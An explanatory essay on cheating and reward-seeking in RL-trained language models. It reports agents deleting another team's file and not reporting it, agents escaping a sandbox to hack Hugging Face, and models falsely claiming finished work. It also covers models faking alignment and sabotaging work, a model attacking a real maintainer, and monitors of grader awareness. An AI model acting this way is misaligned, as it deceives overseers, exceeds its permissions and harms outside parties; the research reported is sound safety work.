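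The safety company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of AI agents on ordinary tasks in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table below shows some of the rates. Those for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

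| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures are good evidence that a highly capable model trained with RL doesn't have to cheat often. Byrnes predicted that visible cheating would be easy to fix. For two companies, that now looks roughly right, although the fix took longer than he expected.

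Gray Swan tests finished models, so its results cannot separate the effects of more RL, better training tasks and extra training against cheating. A low rate could also mean that a model detects that it is being tested, or cheats in ways the testers miss. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about more serious settings. But a model that behaves well on ordinary tasks may still cheat when a task is nearly impossible.

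### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck found a way onto the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and looked for solutions elsewhere. They broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Fortune (2026) reported that they had hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

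Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI identified attempts to cheat by looking up solutions as a main cause. An internal research model was mainly responsible. In one of the training runs behind it, complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and evaluation code, had become more common, and training had reinforced it.

The test made the cheating worse. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the agents spent days on further hacking that could not raise their scores.

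The incident shows that when training rewards cheating, the cheating can carry over into serious harm outside the test. But the agents ran without the protections around OpenAI's public products, and some of them refused to take part. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ChatGPT but less so about the training, because the model still had that tendency without the protections.

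Agents working in groups can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on AI agent swarms, with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had succeeded. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. They learned to do so by reading their teammates' work, without any further training. Repairing training tasks may make the first cheat less likely, but it does not necessarily stop other agents from copying it.

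### What the companies paused and repaired

OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in mid-August, reports that the company's largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL that involves tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

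OpenAI also plans to make more use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the example of 100 tasks, an honest model that earned a point for reporting each faulty task would score 82, the same as the model that cheats. This would remove the reason to cheat, but only if the grader can identify the faulty tasks. Otherwise, a model could earn points by reporting hard tasks as broken.

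Anthropic saw something similar in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had learned to add too many disclaimers because of a reward meant to encourage honesty. It had also begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training to return to a version of the model from before it had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

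Anthropic had been reviewing its environments automatically, but by the spring it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings. After the April overhaul, every repaired environment had to pass a new review before Anthropic used it again. But in the summer, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It then paused training in its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better monitor.

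### Whether repairing the tasks is enough

The argument for fixing training environments is that their flaws are a known cause of cheating. When Baker and colleagues removed the bugs behind two widespread tricks, the tricks largely stopped. Anthropic found that environments which allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour, and a model it deliberately trained on such environments behaved much worse in simulations than its public models. The fixes need not be perfect, because if most attempts to cheat fail and a model cannot tell which will succeed, honest attempts may earn more reward on average. Training can also directly reward models for admitting failure, which further offsets the advantage of any remaining cheats.

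Sceptics reply that developers can repair only the faults they find. A model attempts each task many times in training, and a more capable model will find faults that its reviewers overlook. Baker and colleagues observed informally that the cheats became more complex and harder to detect as OpenAI scaled up RL. They also said that fixing only the faults a monitor catches could gradually steer a model toward cheats that the monitor misses, though they had not seen this happen. Byrnes expects correction to fail altogether once an agent can plan around it.

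A second objection would apply even if every training task were sound. A model that has never met a chance to cheat has not learned to turn one down, and real work offers many. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* therefore argues that developers should give a model good values before RL begins, so that it treats the training as practice for helping people. A commenter objected that such values do not reliably survive RL now and will survive it less well as developers use more of it. The essay's author later withdrew the prediction that Anthropic's approach had made its models better in this respect. Anthropic does not believe that cheating in training was the sole cause of its incidents.

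Fixing the faults that let models cheat seems clearly worthwhile, and sceptics have not shown that the remaining faults must lead to serious cheating. Their argument is weaker in coding, where a developer can rerun a program or write a better test, than in fields such as safety research, where a wrong result is hard to recognise.

Cheating would also be harder to fix in the agents Silver and Sutton propose. A company can withdraw a faulty coding task and correct it before the next training run. A fitness agent would get its reward from a tracker on someone's wrist and keep learning while that person uses the agent. Under the two-level scheme, the user would have to notice that something is wrong and give a lower rating. Anthropic missed some faults in its training tasks even though it had automated checks and specialist staff looking for them.

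## Whether training on results gives a language model goals of its own

A model that cheats on a coding task may have learned only a trick for passing tests, or it may have learned to pursue a high score or something else that accompanied high scores in training. Developers can train away a trick once they find it, but a model with its own goal would have a reason to look for another trick, and perhaps to hide it.

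### How training could bend a model's character

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes step by step how a language model might end up with a goal of its own. Its example is Agent-3, a fictional AI from Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* that does the work of a research engineer autonomously. Pretraining teaches the model to play any role found in human text. Instruction training then fixes one role, probably close to the one the company wanted, such as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. After that, the model goes through a great deal of RL on long tasks that it carries out alone, which Kokotajlo expects to distort the role.

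His main example is honesty. A grader can usually tell whether a model finished a task, but has more trouble telling whether the model was truthful about it, so a strictly honest model will sometimes score lower than a less honest one. Without removing the model's idea of honesty, training can loosen it until lying no longer includes a convenient turn of phrase or a claim the model isn't certain is false. The same could happen to broader principles. If the company's rules tell the model to serve humanity, any time it spends wondering whether its work does so is time away from the task, so training favours a model that quickly concludes that it does.

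Training can also turn a model's means into ends. At first, a model might gather resources or flatter people because doing so helps it be helpful. Reasoning this through every time uses computation, so training gradually removes that step, and the model keeps gathering resources whether or not they help anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to produce unintended drives, but in Kokotajlo's account the model starts with a roughly right character. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes a similar process and suggests that instruction training instills helpfulness more firmly than honesty.

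Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. More than one goal can be prominent at once, so the estimates add up to more than 100%.

| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
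| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, such as resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different situations | 80% | 90% | 80% |

Three people who worked on the same scenario put the chance of reward becoming a model's goal at 50%, 5% and 20%, which suggests that the evidence available in early 2025 could not settle much. They agreed most about the last row, which describes a model that might follow its rules where they plainly apply and pursue a good score everywhere else. Testers would miss the problem unless they happened to try a situation that exposed it.

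### The case for habits without a goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people misunderstand what reward does. In his account, training strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and the model need not have any concept of reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of an AI that learns to pick up rubbish. It might acquire a rule such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the picture, grab it", which applies only in some situations and doesn't mention reward. The CoastRunners boat, which had no concept of a score, fits this description well.

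The usual reply is that a model aiming at anything other than reward will sometimes score lower than it could, and training will then push it toward reward. Kokotajlo considers this the main argument for his 50% estimate, but he lists several weaknesses in it. Training has a limited number of steps, the model's goal may rarely conflict with reward, and most people aren't obsessed with whatever reinforces their own behaviour. Turner's argument shows that reward doesn't have to become the goal, but it is less convincing as a claim that reward can't become the goal of a model that has read about RL and can recognise a grading script.

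Ryan Greenblatt reached a gloomier conclusion from similar premises in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. Greenblatt relied mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, hard tasks, the models often skipped the difficult parts and reported that they had finished. When he asked whether they had followed all instructions, they typically replied right away that they had not. He had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously deliberate lie.

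Greenblatt describes this as seeking apparent success. He attributes most of it to a jumble of motivations that did well in training, not to one coherent goal, and he doesn't see it as intentional sabotage. He still thinks leaving the problem unsolved would be catastrophic. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would decrease greatly within a year on tasks like his, and 45% that it would almost disappear, but he expected it to persist where even experts struggle to check the work. His evidence is one person's experience with unusually difficult tasks. Gray Swan's low cheating rates don't contradict it, because they come from ordinary tasks.

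Another reason to doubt that models have hidden goals is that reasoning models think in readable text. If they regularly plotted against their developers, people should have seen many examples by now. This is fair evidence against elaborate schemes, which would be hard to carry out without writing anything down. But the text has become harder to interpret. OpenAI found that by the end of one model's reinforcement learning, its reasoning about tests and what they reward was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

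A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's use of a monitor that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

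### What a model that only seeks a good score would do

A reward-seeking model chooses actions because it expects them to score well, whatever the user or developer wants. A model that only seeks reward is safer in some ways than one with a secret long-term plan, because it behaves well as long as it expects good behaviour to score well. Kokotajlo points out that developers can also expose it by building a test that really rewards something the rules clearly forbid.

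The danger comes when the grading is poor or absent. With a flawed grader, the model pursues what looks correct, and with no grader, its past good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do. Redwood Research also warns that if developers reward results over longer periods, a model could learn to tamper with whatever will determine its reward weeks later, and a capable enough model might take control of that process. This worry applies more directly to Silver and Sutton's agents than to today's language models, because those agents would collect rewards over months or years.

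Greenblatt also thinks that the way companies choose models could favour a worse kind, one that hides its aims until it has more power. RL favours models that game their training, while companies prefer models that behave well in use, so the two together favour a model that games training and behaves well afterwards. A model hiding its aims would do this, although he notes that less dangerous kinds of model would too.

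### Whether cheating spreads into other misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model that learns to cheat at coding also behaves worse in other ways. They trained it on invented documents about ways to cheat, then used RL on real coding environments from the company's own training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises their finding that the model that learned to cheat also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. This is a small version of the mixture that Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought most likely.

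Preventing the cheating solved the problem, and more varied safety training also helped. A third remedy was to present cheating as acceptable in the training instructions. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to wider misconduct. The acts and the rewards were the same as before, so reward alone can't explain the misconduct. It seems to have depended on what the cheating implied about the model's character. This favours Kokotajlo's account of a bent role over one of separate habits, which would not explain why a trick for passing tests led to sabotage.

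Later attempts found a weaker effect. AISI tried to reproduce the study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models learned to cheat consistently, but only some runs produced severe misconduct. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* found that models trained with RL alone cheated without severe misconduct. The invented documents in Anthropic's study may therefore have contributed to the misconduct by teaching the model what sort of AI cheats, as well as how to cheat.

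In 2026, Anthropic trained a model called Hacker-Opus on 80 environments with exploitable faults. The model sought reward within a task but looked normal elsewhere. This also fits Turner's picture of patterns that only some situations trigger better than it fits a goal that the model pursues everywhere.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In all of these studies, it is hard to tell whether a model aims to help or to get a good score, because both aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards helping. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, separated the two aims by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. A model that pursues the grader's approval should then change its behaviour, but one that has only habits, or aims only to please the user, should not.

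Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code while users preferred single ones, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, not what AI models did, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers first tried the method on three versions of an open model, which they had trained to please a grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

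They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, RL made comparatively little difference.

Another test examined honesty instead of coding style. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

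| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues mostly compare odds, because a percentage close to 0 or 100 has little room to change. The change in belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late version.

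This is the best evidence so far that RL can produce more than habits. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The experiment doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake, because a model that pleased the grader to protect some other aim would give the same result. The trend also varied from test to test, and OpenAI gave the released o3 safety training that these versions lacked.

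Cheating and reward-seeking seem to be connected. Højmark and colleagues tested both the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and a version that other researchers had trained to cheat. The version trained to cheat shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The effect may not be general, however. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by the blogger vigji, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. A course project on one model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that RL on checkable answers doesn't always make a model seek reward, and that the amount or kind of RL may matter.

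### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Biologists have a formula, the Price equation, for how a trait spreads under natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. In its simplest form, with $z$ for the trait, $\bar z$ for its average, and $w$ for how strongly training favours an attempt, scaled so that the average of $w$ is 1:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

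If training makes attempts more common in proportion to their scores, the share of attempts with a given trait changes by the trait's covariance with score, divided by the average score. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and these score 0.8 on average while the rest score 0.6. After one round of training, the share rises to 25%. The reasoning spreads because it goes along with higher scores, even though nobody rewarded the reasoning itself.

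Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

An invented example shows why variety in training environments could matter. A model trains for 12 rounds. It can succeed in each environment with a local trick that works only there, or by reasoning about what the grader rewards, which works everywhere. At the start, each local trick is 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader, and each round doubles every approach that worked in it. If all 12 rounds use the same environment, both approaches double 12 times and the trick stays 100 times as common. If each round uses a different environment,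 each trick doubles only once, while reasoning about the grader doubles 12 times and ends up about 20 times as common as any one trick.

*Physics of RL* finds the same tendency in a more careful toy model. With enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

But doing what the user asked also works in many environments, so variety helps that strategy too. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. Fixing faulty tasks should reduce that advantage, though training on sound tasks wouldn't discourage reward-seeking. The theory makes Larsen's 5% for reward look low, at least for models trained on many imperfect tasks, but it doesn't predict how strong the effect is in a real model.

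### When the target is real

Models might do serious harm even when they don't think a test is fake. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to AISI, no harm resulted.

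AISI replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when AISI asked it separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

The replays are evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt. They don't rule it out, because a model may not believe what it reads in a prompt. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs through training instead. The attack also doesn't require a lasting goal, since a model determined to complete its test could have done the same. It fits Kokotajlo's account of a bent role fairly well, because the model could still recognise harm but attacked anyway. Newer Claude models attacked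 less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their restraint may not carry over to real work.
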